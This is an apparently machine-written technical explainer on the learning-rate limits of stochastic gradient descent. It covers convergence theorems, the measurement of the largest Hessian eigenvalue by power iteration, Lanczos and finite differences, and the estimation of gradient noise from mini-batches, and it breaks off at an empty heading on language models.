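Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, study this case and argue that modern networks come close to it, because they have enough parameters to drive the training loss nearly to zero. They assume convex single-example losses with smoothness constant β₁, and an average loss that has smoothness constant β and curves upwards in every direction. SGD then converges exponentially fast at the constant rate

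η = B / (β₁ + β(B − 1)).

The two-example model has β₁ = 9 and β = 5, so this rate is 0.11 at B = 1, 0.185 at B = 10 and at most 0.2. The half-ceiling rule gives 0.12 and 0.19 at the same batch sizes. The rate still rises with batch size and then saturates, with the transition at about B = β₁/β + 1, which is 2.8 here.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The standard theorems for SGD start from the worst-case one-step calculation, with two quantities made global. The smoothness constant β takes the place of λ_max, and a fixed number σ² that bounds the variance everywhere takes the place of tr(Σ). At every point, for every η, the descent lemma then gives

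E[L(θ − ηĝ)] − L(θ) ≤ −η(1 − ηβ/2)‖g‖² + ½η²βσ²/B.

To turn this into a statement about a run, add up the inequality over K steps. The changes in loss on the left telescope into the total change, which can't be lower than L_inf − L₀, where L₀ is the starting loss and L_inf is a lower bound on the loss. If η is below 2/β, rearranging gives

average of E‖g‖² over the run ≤ [2(L₀ − L_inf)/(ηK) + ηβσ²/B] / (2 − ηβ).

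*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) proves a bound of this kind for losses that need not be convex. *Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Umeda and Iiduka, 2024) gives a version with the batch size explicit. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second, ηβσ²/B, does not, so it leaves a noise floor below which the theorem can't guarantee the gradient will fall.

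The theorem requires η < 2/β however large the noise is, while noise can lower the one-step ceiling to almost nothing. The two results are consistent because they guarantee different things. The theorem guarantees that the average squared gradient eventually falls to about the floor, while a rate below the one-step ceiling guarantees that the next step lowers the expected loss.

The same inequality links them. With β and σ² in the worst-case ceiling, the ceiling equals η when

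‖g‖² = ηβσ² / (B(2 − ηβ)),

which is exactly the noise floor. While the squared gradient is above the floor, every step lowers the expected loss. Once it is below, a step may raise it.

With β = 20, σ² = 400 and B = 100, the floor at η = 0.05 is 4. The squared gradient in the example is 1, which is below the floor, so the theorem does not guarantee that the next step lowers the expected loss. At η = 0.01 the floor is 0.44, and the theorem does guarantee a decrease. These are worst-case results. With the exact terms gᵀHg = 2 and tr(HΣ) = 800, even the step at η = 0.05 lowers the expected loss by 0.0375.

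*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) proves a stronger result for a loss that curves upwards by at least c in every direction. At a fixed rate η of at most 1/β, the upper bound on the expected gap to the minimum loss approaches ηβσ²/(2cB), and its excess over that value is multiplied by 1 − ηc at each step. Halving the rate halves that value but roughly doubles the number of steps needed to approach it. This is why practitioners often cut the learning rate when progress stalls. The 1/β limit on the fixed rate applies at any batch size, so a batch B times larger does not always permit a rate B times higher.

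Shrinking the learning rate or enlarging the batch can remove the floor. The first method uses a schedule whose rates sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, a condition that goes back to Robbins and Monro in 1951. Umeda and Iiduka show that with a constant batch size B and practical schedules such as cosine decay, the bound on the gradient's length stops falling at a level proportional to 1/√B. If the batch grows geometrically during the run, the bound keeps falling in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

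### Which assumptions fail in neural networks

The bounded-variance assumption fails even for the two-example model. Its gradient variance is 16w², which is 16 at w = 1 and 160,000 at w = 100, so no fixed σ² bounds it for every w. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright, 2025) covers the general case of linear least squares. *Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* (Fazla, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to neural-network training, where the variance also grows with distance from the solution.

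Weaker conditions can replace the assumption of bounded variance. In *Better Theory for SGD in the Nonconvex World*, Khaled and Richtárik (2020) show that a popular relaxation, which lets the variance grow with ‖g‖², fails for a simple problem with two examples. Their alternative lets the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient grow with both ‖g‖² and the height of the loss above its lower bound. This holds for ordinary mini-batch sampling if each example's loss is smooth and bounded below. Alacaoglu and colleagues describe a still weaker condition, from the 1950s and 1960s, that lets the noise grow with the squared distance from a reference point. Recent analyses for convex, smooth losses make no variance assumption, according to *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025).

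Fazla and colleagues prove that under the weakest noise condition, where noise grows with squared distance, the worst-case number of stochastic gradients needed to reach a gradient of length ε grows as ε⁻⁶, compared with ε⁻⁴ under bounded variance. Halving the target length then takes 64 times as many gradients instead of 16.

The assumption of global smoothness also fails, since a network's loss generally has no finite β. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that analyses based on this assumption prescribe tiny constant learning rates that differ greatly from the tuned rates people use. The paper instead assumes a separate smoothness condition for each layer, with a bound that can grow with the size of the gradient.

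*Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) estimated smoothness between successive points on the training paths of several deep-learning benchmarks, and the estimates appeared bounded in all of them. But on ImageNet, the measured value rose whenever the learning rate fell, so a β measured at one learning rate can't be used in the theorem to justify another.

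The one-step ceiling relies on neither assumption, because it uses only the Hessian and the noise at the current point, but it does assume that the quadratic model holds over the length of the step. At a given learning rate, noise makes the typical step longer by a factor of √(1 + noise ratio), which is 6.4 for the example at B = 10. The worst-case ceiling falls by the full factor of 41, so a step at that ceiling is 6.4 times shorter than a noise-free step at 2/λ_max. The curvature should change less over this shorter step, making the quadratic model more accurate than at the noise-free limit. McCandlish and colleagues suspected that third-order terms matter less than an imperfectly tuned learning rate.

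## How is the largest Hessian eigenvalue measured in a large network?

The worst-case one-step ceiling on the learning rate depends on λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but a large network's Hessian is too big to store. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol, 2019) puts the storage at about 20 terabytes even for a digit classifier with 3.3 million parameters. Practical methods instead multiply the Hessian by one vector at a time, which takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient, and estimate λ_max from a short series of these products.

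### Multiplying by the Hessian without building it

A Hessian-vector product Hv describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move along v. To compute it exactly, hold v fixed and take the number gᵀv, which is the sum of the gⱼvⱼ. The derivative of gⱼ with respect to θᵢ is Hᵢⱼ, and v doesn't depend on θ, so the derivative of gᵀv with respect to θᵢ is the sum of the Hᵢⱼvⱼ. That sum is the i-th entry of Hv, so

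Hv = ∇(gᵀv).

Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients by applying the chain rule to every operation in a program, can do this in two backward passes. The first pass computes g and records the operations involved. The program then computes gᵀv, and the second pass differentiates that number. *PyHessian* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) presents a software library built on this identity.

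For example, the two-weight loss (θ₁θ₂)² has gradient g = (2θ₁θ₂², 2θ₁²θ₂). For v = (1, 0), gᵀv is 2θ₁θ₂², whose derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are 2θ₂² and 4θ₁θ₂. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 1 this gives Hv = (2, 4), the first column of the Hessian. The second column is (4, 2).

Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, computed the same product differently. He differentiated every equation of the gradient calculation along v, so that the calculation produces each quantity together with its rate of change as the weights move in that direction. The rates of change of the gradient's entries are the entries of Hv. The procedure involves no approximation and takes about as much computation as the gradient.

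Hessian-vector products take somewhat longer in current software. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, an ICLR blog post, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed several methods on an image network and two transformers (the architecture behind most language models). In JAX, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient. In PyTorch, it took four to five times as long on the transformers. A product used two to three times as much memory as a gradient. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about 5 seconds per product on 128 images for ResNet-50, which has about 23 million parameters, on an ordinary Apple processor.

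Exact Hessian-vector products require the software to provide a second derivative for every operation in the network. Kalra and colleagues point out that this often rules out fast attention kernels such as Flash Attention. These are optimized routines for attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text, and most of them lack second derivatives.

Finite differences avoid the problem, because they need only ordinary gradients. For a small distance r and a unit vector v,

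Hv ≈ [g(θ + rv) − g(θ − rv)] / (2r).

If r is too large, the curvature changes between the two points, but if it is too small, the two gradients are nearly identical, so rounding errors dominate their difference. Pearlmutter raised this objection to the simpler one-sided version, which compares g(θ + rv) with g(θ).

Granziol and Juarev (2026) worked out the best r in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*. The error from changing curvature scales as r² and the rounding error as 1/r, so the best r is proportional to the cube root of the arithmetic's precision. With 32-bit numbers, they expect the best r to be between 0.001 and 0.01, with an error of about 10⁻⁵ in the product. With the coarser 16-bit format bfloat16, the best r is about 0.1 and the error about 10⁻².

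On a language model with 160 million parameters, the usable values of r were smaller than this estimate. Large eigenvalues stood out from the rest for r between 0.0001 and 0.001, but at 0.00001 and at 0.01 the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. It therefore makes sense to try several values of r when using finite differences. Because the method needs only gradients, it also works when a model's parameters are spread over many processors. Granziol and Juarev ran it on a model with 120 billion parameters.

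Measuring each layer separately is a shortcut that ignores the interactions between layers. It can make the learning-rate limit too high, because no single block of a Hessian can have a larger top eigenvalue than the whole. In the two-weight example, each weight alone has curvature 2, while the full Hessian has λ_max = 6, so the limit would come out as 1 instead of 1/3. Granziol and Juarev tested the shortcut on a model with 600 million parameters by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors, with and without the entries that link different layers. Leaving those entries out changed the product by about 94% of its length on average.

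### Power iteration

Power iteration turns these products into an estimate of λ_max:

1. Choose a random vector and scale it to length 1. Call it v.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Compute vᵀHv, the Rayleigh quotient. It is the curvature along v and the current estimate of λ_max.
4. Divide Hv by its length and make the result the new v.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the estimate barely changes.

Repeated multiplication turns v towards the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. To see how fast, number the eigenvalues by absolute value, so that λ₁ is the largest, and suppose for now that λ₁ is positive and therefore equal to λ_max. Write the starting vector as a sum of eigenvectors with coefficients aᵢ. Each product multiplies aᵢ by λᵢ, so after t rounds the coefficients are proportional to aᵢλᵢᵗ. The Rayleigh quotient is the average of the eigenvalues weighted by the squares of these coefficients,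 which makes its error

λ₁ − vᵀHv = Σ (λ₁ − λᵢ)aᵢ²λᵢ²ᵗ / Σ aᵢ²λᵢ²ᵗ.

In the numerator, no difference λ₁ − λᵢ exceeds λ₁ − λ_min, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue, and for i ≥ 2 no |λᵢ| exceeds |λ₂|. The denominator is at least a₁²λ₁²ᵗ. Therefore

λ₁ − vᵀHv ≤ (λ₁ − λ_min) · tan²φ · (λ₂/λ₁)²ᵗ,

where φ is the angle between the starting vector and the top eigenvector. The exponent is 2t because the coefficients enter the quotient squared. The tangent of the angle itself shrinks only by a factor of |λ₂/λ₁| per round, so the eigenvalue becomes accurate well before the eigenvector does.

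The two-weight Hessian has eigenvalues 6 and −2, and its top eigenvector points along (1, 1). Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives:

| Products computed | Direction of v | Rayleigh quotient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (5, 4) | 5.902 | 0.098 |
| 4 | (13, 14) | 5.989 | 0.011 |

The error soon falls by a factor of about (6/2)² = 9 with each Hessian-vector product. Every estimate is below 6 because no direction has higher curvature than that. Stopping early therefore overestimates the learning-rate limit 2/λ_max, so a rate that appears safe may be unstable. After two products, the estimated limit is 0.385 instead of 0.333.

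In a large network with d parameters, a random starting vector is nearly perpendicular to any given eigenvector, so tan²φ is typically about d. For a billion parameters, the bound guarantees an error below 1% of λ₁ − λ_min after about 19 rounds if λ₂ is half of λ₁, but only after about 121 if λ₂ is nine tenths of λ₁.

The bound is pessimistic because it treats every other eigenvalue as being as large as λ₂. Most of a network's eigenvalues are near zero, and a single product nearly removes their directions from v. A narrow gap also affects the eigenvalue estimate less than the eigenvector estimate. If λ₂ is 99% of λ₁, any mixture of the top two eigenvectors gives a quotient within 1% of λ₁, even if v takes hundreds more rounds to converge to one of them. LeCun and colleagues found that about ten rounds typically gave a good estimate on their networks.

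### Negative eigenvalues and the Lanczos method

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may not be λ_max, the largest eigenvalue when sign is counted. If a negative eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, the vector v converges to a direction in which the loss curves downwards, and the Rayleigh quotient is negative.

A tie in magnitude between the largest and most negative eigenvalues is harder to recognize. If the target output of the two-weight network is 1 instead of 0, its loss is (θ₁θ₂ − 1)², and the Hessian at θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 has eigenvalues 2 and −2. Starting from (1, 0), power iteration alternates between the two coordinate axes, and its estimate is always 0. Adding a constant to all the eigenvalues fixes both cases. In this example, H + 2I has eigenvalues 4 and 0, and one iteration from (1, 0) finds the eigenvector for 4. Subtracting the added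 2 from 4 gives λ_max = 2.

How often this matters depends on the stage of training. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) found that large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum of image networks at initialization and disappeared within the first 1% of training steps. In Alain and colleagues' digit classifier, the top positive eigenvalues were much larger in magnitude than the negative ones. Granziol and Juarev, however, found very large negative eigenvalues in the finished 120-billion-parameter model, though they measured it on text that may differ from its training data.

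The Lanczos method handles negative eigenvalues without a shift and usually needs fewer Hessian-vector products than power iteration. It combines information from all the vectors it computes, while power iteration keeps only the latest. Lanczos builds a set of perpendicular unit vectors q₁, q₂, …. At each step it computes Hqₖ, subtracts the parts that lie along qₖ and qₖ₋₁, and scales the remainder to length 1 to get qₖ₊₁. In exact arithmetic, this remainder is also perpendicular to all the earlier vectors.

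The curvatures along the qₖ and the lengths of the remainders fill a small matrix T, which has one row per product and nonzero entries only on and next to its diagonal. The largest eigenvalue of T is the greatest curvature along any combination of the q vectors. Those combinations include every vector that power iteration would have produced, so with the same number of products, the Lanczos estimate is at least as high, and it never exceeds λ_max. In the example with eigenvalues 2 and −2, two products give both exactly, because the example has only two parameters and the q vectors cover the whole space.

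Lanczos has the greatest advantage over power iteration when λ₁ and λ₂ are close. If λ₂ is 99% of λ₁ and no eigenvalue is negative, the error bound for power iteration shrinks by about 2% per Hessian-vector product, while the bound for Lanczos eventually shrinks by about a third per product.

Lanczos needs more memory, because rounding errors gradually make the q vectors less perpendicular. T then has ghost eigenvalues, which are copies of eigenvalues the method has already found. The usual remedy is to store all the q vectors and make each new one perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 100 vectors in 32-bit numbers take 2.8 terabytes. In *HessFormer* (2025), which measured a 70-billion-parameter model, the loss of perpendicularity limited Lanczos to ten steps. Granziol and Juarev found that storing the vectors in bfloat16, which halves the memory, hardly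 changed the spectrum.

*Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning language models, uses Lanczos instead of power iteration to find the most positive eigenvalue rather than the one largest in absolute value. It runs Lanczos for up to 100 steps in 32-bit arithmetic and reorthogonalizes the vectors along the way. Ghorbani and colleagues used 90 steps over the full ImageNet training set to estimate the whole spectrum. For a ResNet-18, one such run took about half as long as training the network.

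### Why a mini-batch makes the curvature look too high

Using the full training set for every Hessian-vector product takes a lot of computation, so most measurements use a sample. Each product is then correct on average, because the Hessian of the training loss is the average of the single-example Hessians. However, the estimate of the largest eigenvalue tends to be too high.

Let H_B be the Hessian of a random mini-batch and u the top eigenvector of the full Hessian H. For every mini-batch, the greatest curvature in any direction is at least the curvature along u:

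λ_max(H_B) ≥ uᵀH_B u.

The average of the right-hand side over mini-batches is uᵀHu, which equals λ_max(H), so the average of λ_max(H_B) is at least λ_max(H). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average.

Measuring λ_max on a mini-batch can overestimate its value on the full training set. For example, a training set might have two examples, one with curvature 4 along the first axis and none along the second, and the other with the reverse. Their average Hessian has curvature 2 in every direction, so λ_max = 2. A mini-batch of one example always gives 4. A mini-batch of two independent draws gives 4 half the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts showed that a larger sample reduces this bias.

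The bias makes 2/λ_max too low, which is the safe direction, whereas stopping power iteration early makes it too high. The two errors can partly cancel, so an estimate can look plausible even when both are large. Checking for them requires more products on the same sample, and then a larger sample. Using the same examples for every product within one estimate also helps, because otherwise the matrix changes between rounds and the estimate keeps fluctuating.

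Very large samples seem unnecessary. *Learning Rate Matters* reports stable estimates from about 500 training examples. Granziol and Juarev increased their sample from 1% to 30% of a text collection and saw no meaningful change in the spectrum of the 160-million-parameter model. Both results concern language models and may not hold for other networks or stages of training.

### The 1992 recipe

LeCun and colleagues had combined most of these ideas by 1992. Ordinary power iteration with finite differences required two gradients over the whole training set per round, so ten rounds cost as much as about 20 passes of training. They replaced the full-data average with a running average over single examples:

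1. Start with a random vector Ψ of length 1.
2. Pick one training example and compute its gradient at the current weights.
3. Move the weights a small distance r along Ψ's direction, and compute the gradient for the same example again.
4. Divide the difference of the two gradients by r, which gives an approximate Hessian-vector product for that example.
5. Replace Ψ by (1 − γ)Ψ plus γ times this product, where γ is a small number such as 0.01.
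6. Restore the weights and repeat with another example until the length of Ψ settles.
7. Use 1/‖Ψ‖ as the learning rate.

Because γ is small, Ψ changes little as it accumulates products from many examples, so it reflects the average Hessian. This largely avoids the upward bias of single-example eigenvalues. According to LeCun and colleagues, a large γ instead makes the estimate slightly too low.

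The running average also suppresses directions with negative eigenvalues. On average, an update multiplies the part of Ψ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ by 1 − γ + γλᵢ/‖Ψ‖. Once ‖Ψ‖ has reached λ_max, this factor is 1 for the top eigenvector and smaller for the others. Even for an eigenvalue of −10λ_max, the factor is 0.89 at γ = 0.01, so the part of Ψ in that direction decays. The (1 − γ)Ψ term has the same effect as adding a constant to every eigenvalue.

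The recipe was tested on two digit-reading networks. The smaller one had 1,278 free parameters, few enough to compute its full Hessian on 300 examples. Conventional eigenvalue software, full power iteration and the running average gave largest eigenvalues within 1% of each other. On a set of 1,000 examples, the running average came within 10% of the correct value in fewer than 200 presentations, less than a fifth of one pass through the data. Depending on the starting weights, λ_max was between 80 and 250 for the smaller network and between 250 and 400 for the larger, which had 23,860 weights. The predicted learning rates therefore ranged from 0.0025 to 0.0125.

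The close match between the predicted and best learning rates was observed on two small networks, in runs of up to five passes through the training data. Other training sets and starting weights gave similar results. Each step used only one example, yet the rule 1/λ_max has no term for gradient noise, so the one-step formula for noisy gradients doesn't imply the match.

LeCun and colleagues also wrote that the best rate changed only slightly early in training but might have to fall in long runs. They describe SGD as eventually passing from "getting near the minimum" to "wobbling around". In the wobbling phase, gradient noise pushes the one-step ceiling on the learning rate towards zero even if λ_max stays the same.

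### Reusing the last eigenvector

LeCun and colleagues measured λ_max once, before training. Tracking it throughout a run requires many estimates, and starting each one from a new random vector wastes most of the Hessian-vector products. In *Taming Curvature*, Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) start each power iteration from the top eigenvector of the previous training step, and report that fewer than five products per step are then enough.

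Their justification is a theorem about how slowly that eigenvector turns. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance and that the gap between its two largest eigenvalues is at least δ. Then the angle between the old and new top eigenvectors satisfies

sin(angle) ≤ 2ρ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ / δ.

The old eigenvector therefore stays useful when training steps are short and the gap is wide. The published statement omits the factor of 2 that appears in the underlying Davis–Kahan theorem. The paper's bound on the Rayleigh quotient should also have the factor λ₁ − λ_min instead of λ₁ − λ₂. Neither correction changes the argument.

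To test the theorem, Ramasinghe and colleagues computed exact Hessians for a four-layer transformer at successive training steps. The angle between the old and new top eigenvectors was typically below 0.1 radians. At 0.1 radians, the Rayleigh quotient along the old eigenvector differs from λ_max by at most about 1% of λ_max − λ_min, before any power iteration. Compared with a random start in a billion dimensions, starting from the old eigenvector saves about 18 Hessian-vector products if λ₂ is half of λ₁, and about 120 if it is nine tenths. On the same transformer, they found that five products from the old eigenvector gave a more accurate estimate than 20 from a random start, with errors that varied less between runs.

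They then used the estimator on models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained with a variant of Adam. To measure curvature after Adam's rescaling, the program only has to rescale the vector before and after each Hessian-vector product. LeCun and colleagues described this technique in 1992 for networks with a separate learning rate for each weight.

The estimate could be checked against exact values only on the small transformer, because the full Hessian of a billion-parameter model is too large to compute. The theorem also gives no guarantee when the gap between the top two eigenvalues closes. If the curvature along a second direction overtakes the curvature along the first, the new top eigenvector is nearly perpendicular to the old one, and a few Hessian-vector products may still return the old direction's curvature. The exact measurements showed rare jumps in this angle.

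Each Hessian-vector product takes as much computation as two to four gradients on the same amount of data, so five take as much as 10 to 20. Measuring at every step would therefore take far more computation than training unless the products use a much smaller batch. Measuring less often would save computation, but the eigenvector turns further between measurements.

### Searching for the limit with forward passes

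Kalra and colleagues measure curvature without second derivatives. Given the update direction u that the optimizer has already computed, they search for the critical learning rate, the smallest η at which L(θ − ηu) exceeds L(θ). Their measure, critical sharpness, is 2 divided by that rate. The search requires only the loss at a few trial values of η, so each trial takes one forward pass and works with any attention kernel.

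Starting from a guess, the program doubles η until the loss is above its current value, or halves η until the loss is below that value. This gives two rates, one twice the other, with the critical rate between them. The program then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the critical rate, until the two ends differ by less than a sixteenth.

Suppose the critical rate is 0.5 and the first guess is 0.3. A step at 0.3 lowers the loss and a step at 0.6 raises it, so the critical rate lies between them. Testing 0.45, 0.525, 0.4875 and 0.50625 narrows the interval to 0.4875–0.50625, whose midpoint is 0.497. The whole search takes six forward passes. Each later search starts from the previous answer, which usually changes little between training steps, and Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six passes. The first search can take longer, as can one after a sudden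 instability, so they cap the doubling or halving at 40 trials.

The search measures the one-step learning-rate ceiling along one update, not λ_max. On a quadratic loss with exact gradients, critical sharpness equals the directional curvature, which can be far below λ_max. In the earlier quadratic with curvatures 20 and 0.1, the search would therefore not reveal the risk of divergence until the gradient had turned towards the steep direction.

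On a real network, the search has an advantage over both λ_max and the directional curvature because it evaluates the actual loss at the end of the step. It therefore accounts for any change in curvature along the way, which the quadratic model leaves out. On the earlier loss eˣ − x, the search would find the true limit, whereas the limit computed from the curvature at the starting point is much too large.

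The critical rate also depends on the data used to evaluate the loss. If the program uses the same mini-batch that produced the update, it finds the limit for that mini-batch's loss. A lower rate can still raise the training loss, because the update follows the mini-batch's sampling noise as well as the true gradient. Evaluating the loss on separate examples removes this bias, but the result then depends on which examples are chosen. In noisy training, an update can point uphill on the new examples. If it does, every positive rate raises their loss and the critical rate is zero.

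## How are gradient noise and the full ceiling estimated?

Power iteration gives λ_max. The worst-case one-step ceiling also needs the squared gradient length ‖g‖² and the noise trace tr(Σ). The exact ceiling,

2‖g‖² / (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B),

needs gᵀHg and tr(HΣ) instead of λ_max. SGD never computes the true gradient g, so estimates of these terms have to come from mini-batches. A few ordinary gradients and one Hessian-vector product are enough, provided the mini-batches are independent of each other.

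### The squared gradient and the noise

The squared length of a mini-batch gradient overestimates ‖g‖² by tr(Σ)/B on average. At a noise ratio of 4, its average is five times ‖g‖².

Two independent mini-batches remove this bias. If their gradients are ĝ₁ = g + e₁ and ĝ₂ = g + e₂, then

ĝ₁ᵀĝ₂ = ‖g‖² + gᵀe₁ + gᵀe₂ + e₁ᵀe₂,

and the last three terms average to zero. *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* (2026) describes this estimator for two disjoint parts of one batch. In a finite dataset, disjoint parts are not quite independent. A derivation in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) implies that the inner product is then too low by tr(Σ)/(N − 1) for N training examples. With 50,000 examples and tr(Σ) = 400 the error is 0.008, which is negligible when ‖g‖² is 1 but not when it is 0.01. Drawing the two batches separately avoids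 it.

The noise trace can come from single-example gradients. *EE-Grad* (2017) uses the standard formula: add up the squared lengths of n single-example gradients, subtract n times the squared length of their mean, and divide by n − 1. Training software normally returns only the average gradient, however, so it is easier to compare two batches. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels g, and with b examples in each batch the squared length of the difference averages 2tr(Σ)/b. Therefore

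tr(Σ) ≈ (b/2)‖ĝ₁ − ĝ₂‖².

Large training runs already compute what these formulas need, because each processor computes a gradient on its share of the batch before the software averages the results. *OpenGNS* estimates ‖g‖² and tr(Σ) from the squared lengths of the small-batch and full-batch gradients, because noise inflates the first more than the second. If the small-batch squared length is averaged over all processors, the estimate of ‖g‖² is the average inner product between the gradients of every pair of processors. The *OpenGNS* runs smooth the two estimates separately with moving averages before dividing one by the other.

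Schaul and colleagues also used moving averages, but of the gradient itself. Their memory length τ grows while the gradient is mostly noise and shrinks when it is mostly signal. The squared norm of the averaged gradient still overestimates ‖g‖² by tr(Σ)/(B(2τ − 1)) on average. With tr(Σ)/B = 4 and τ = 100, this bias is about 0.02, which is small compared with ‖g‖² early in training but twice ‖g‖² once ‖g‖² has fallen to 0.01.

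### The curvature term

Let H₃ be the Hessian of a third independent mini-batch. One Hessian-vector product gives H₃ĝ₁, and two inner products then give two estimates:

- ĝ₁ᵀH₃ĝ₁ averages to gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/b.
- ĝ₂ᵀH₃ĝ₁ averages to gᵀHg, because the errors in ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ are independent.

Their difference estimates tr(HΣ)/b, so the same measurements give the ceiling at any batch size. Yao and colleagues estimate tr(H) in a similar way, by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v whose entries are independent with variance 1. Here v is the gradient error, which has covariance Σ/b, so the average estimates tr(HΣ)/b.

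The Hessian needs its own batch because examples with large gradients often have high curvature. In the earlier two-example model, the single-example gradients are w and 9w and the curvatures are 1 and 9. At one example per step, the average of ĝᵀHĝ is 5 × 41w² = 205w² when the gradient and Hessian use independent examples, but (1 + 729)w²/2 = 365w² when they use the same example.

Computing the numerator and denominator from the same batch gives 2‖ĝ‖²/ĝᵀH_Bĝ, where H_B is that batch's Hessian. Like a single-batch line search, this gives the learning-rate limit for that batch's loss. On the noisy parabola with curvature 20, it is 0.1 everywhere, even at the minimum of the training loss, where the one-step ceiling is zero. There, a step towards the batch's own minimum lowers the batch's loss but raises the training loss. Averaging the numerator and denominator separately over many batches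 gives 2 divided by the batch sharpness, which also differs from the ceiling.

The early random-matrix account by Granziol and colleagues gives the size of the upward bias in a mini-batch's top eigenvalue. It treats the mini-batch Hessian as the full Hessian plus a random symmetric matrix. For a network with P parameters, a typical variance σ² in each Hessian entry, and a batch much smaller than the dataset, their formula is

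λ_max(H_B) ≈ λ_max + Pσ²/(Bλ_max), provided B > Pσ²/λ_max².

Below that batch size, the largest eigenvalue of the mini-batch Hessian is about 2σ√(P/B), which depends on sampling noise but not on the true λ_max. For example, with λ_max = 20 and Pσ² = 40,000, the formula for larger batches gives 20.5 at B = 4,000, 25 at B = 400 and 40 at B = 100. At B = 25, the small-batch formula gives 80. The theory assumes that the full Hessian has only a few large eigenvalues. It applies to the top eigenvalue of a mini-batch Hessian, not to the inner products above, which are correct on average at any batch size.

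### The procedure and its cost

To estimate the ceiling at a fixed θ:

1. Draw three independent mini-batches of b examples.
2. Compute ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ on the first two. This takes two backward passes.
3. Compute H₃ĝ₁ on the third. This takes two more.
4. Record ĝ₁ᵀĝ₂, ‖ĝ₁ − ĝ₂‖², ĝ₁ᵀH₃ĝ₁ and ĝ₂ᵀH₃ĝ₁.
5. Repeat with new batches and average each of the four numbers separately.
6. Put the averages into the formulas. Averaging the ceilings from each round instead would let a few rounds with tiny denominators dominate.

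Each round takes four backward passes, so 20 rounds take 80. A round takes about as long as four to seven gradient computations, because its Hessian-vector product takes as long as two to five of them. The worst-case ceiling also requires λ_max, and estimating it with ten rounds of power iteration adds 20 backward passes.

The table shows invented measurements for the earlier example at b = 100, averaged over 20 rounds. In the late stage, the parameters are ten times closer to the minimum.

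| Quantity | Early, true | Early, measured | Late, true | Late, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ĝ₁ᵀĝ₂ | 1 | 1.1 | 0.01 | −0.06 |
| ‖ĝ₁ − ĝ₂‖² | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 7.9 |
| ĝ₁ᵀH₃ĝ₁ | 10 | 10.4 | 8.02 | 8.1 |
| ĝ₂ᵀH₃ĝ₁ | 2 | 2.2 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Ceiling at B = 100 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.0025 | −0.015 |

The early measurements produce ceilings close to the true values. They give tr(Σ) ≈ 50 × 8.2 = 410, so with λ_max = 20 the estimated worst-case ceiling is 0.021, compared with a true value of 0.02. They also give tr(HΣ) ≈ 100 × (10.4 − 2.2) = 820, so at B = 400 the estimated ceiling is 2.2/(2.2 + 2.05) = 0.52, compared with a true value of 0.5.

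The late estimate is useless, since a negative learning rate has no meaning here. The only serious problem is the first row.

### Why the estimate fails late in training

The error in ĝ₁ᵀĝ₂ comes mostly from e₁ᵀe₂, which doesn't shrink when g does. If the noise is spread evenly over 100 directions, including the direction of g, the standard deviation of ĝ₁ᵀĝ₂ is about 0.49 per round early in training and 0.40 late. Averaging over 20 rounds reduces it to 0.11 and 0.09. Late in training, the error is therefore nine times as large as the 0.01 being measured. Another 20 rounds could easily give 0.10, which would make the estimated ceiling ten times too high.

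Taking the inner product of every pair of the 40 gradients from those 20 rounds gives 780 inner products instead of 20. This cuts the late error to about 0.016, which is still larger than ‖g‖². It requires no extra backward passes, only the sum of the gradients and the sum of their squared lengths. Measuring ‖g‖² to within 10% takes about 1,800 examples early in training and about 180,000 late.

Replacing negative estimates with zero makes them look sensible but brings back some bias, as *Unfolding without Iterations, Adversaries, or Surrogates* notes for its own loss. If the late estimates from 20 rounds are normally distributed, this raises their average from 0.01 to about 0.04 and makes the average ceiling four times too high.

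Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) had the same difficulty with real language models in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They averaged over 4,096 batches at each checkpoint of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but some individual estimates of ‖g‖² were still negative. They reported confidence intervals for the noise scale, tr(Σ)/‖g‖², and replaced negative bounds with zero. When the lower bound on ‖g‖² is zero, the noise scale has no finite upper bound, and the data are consistent with a one-step ceiling of nearly zero.

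### Noise measurements in language models

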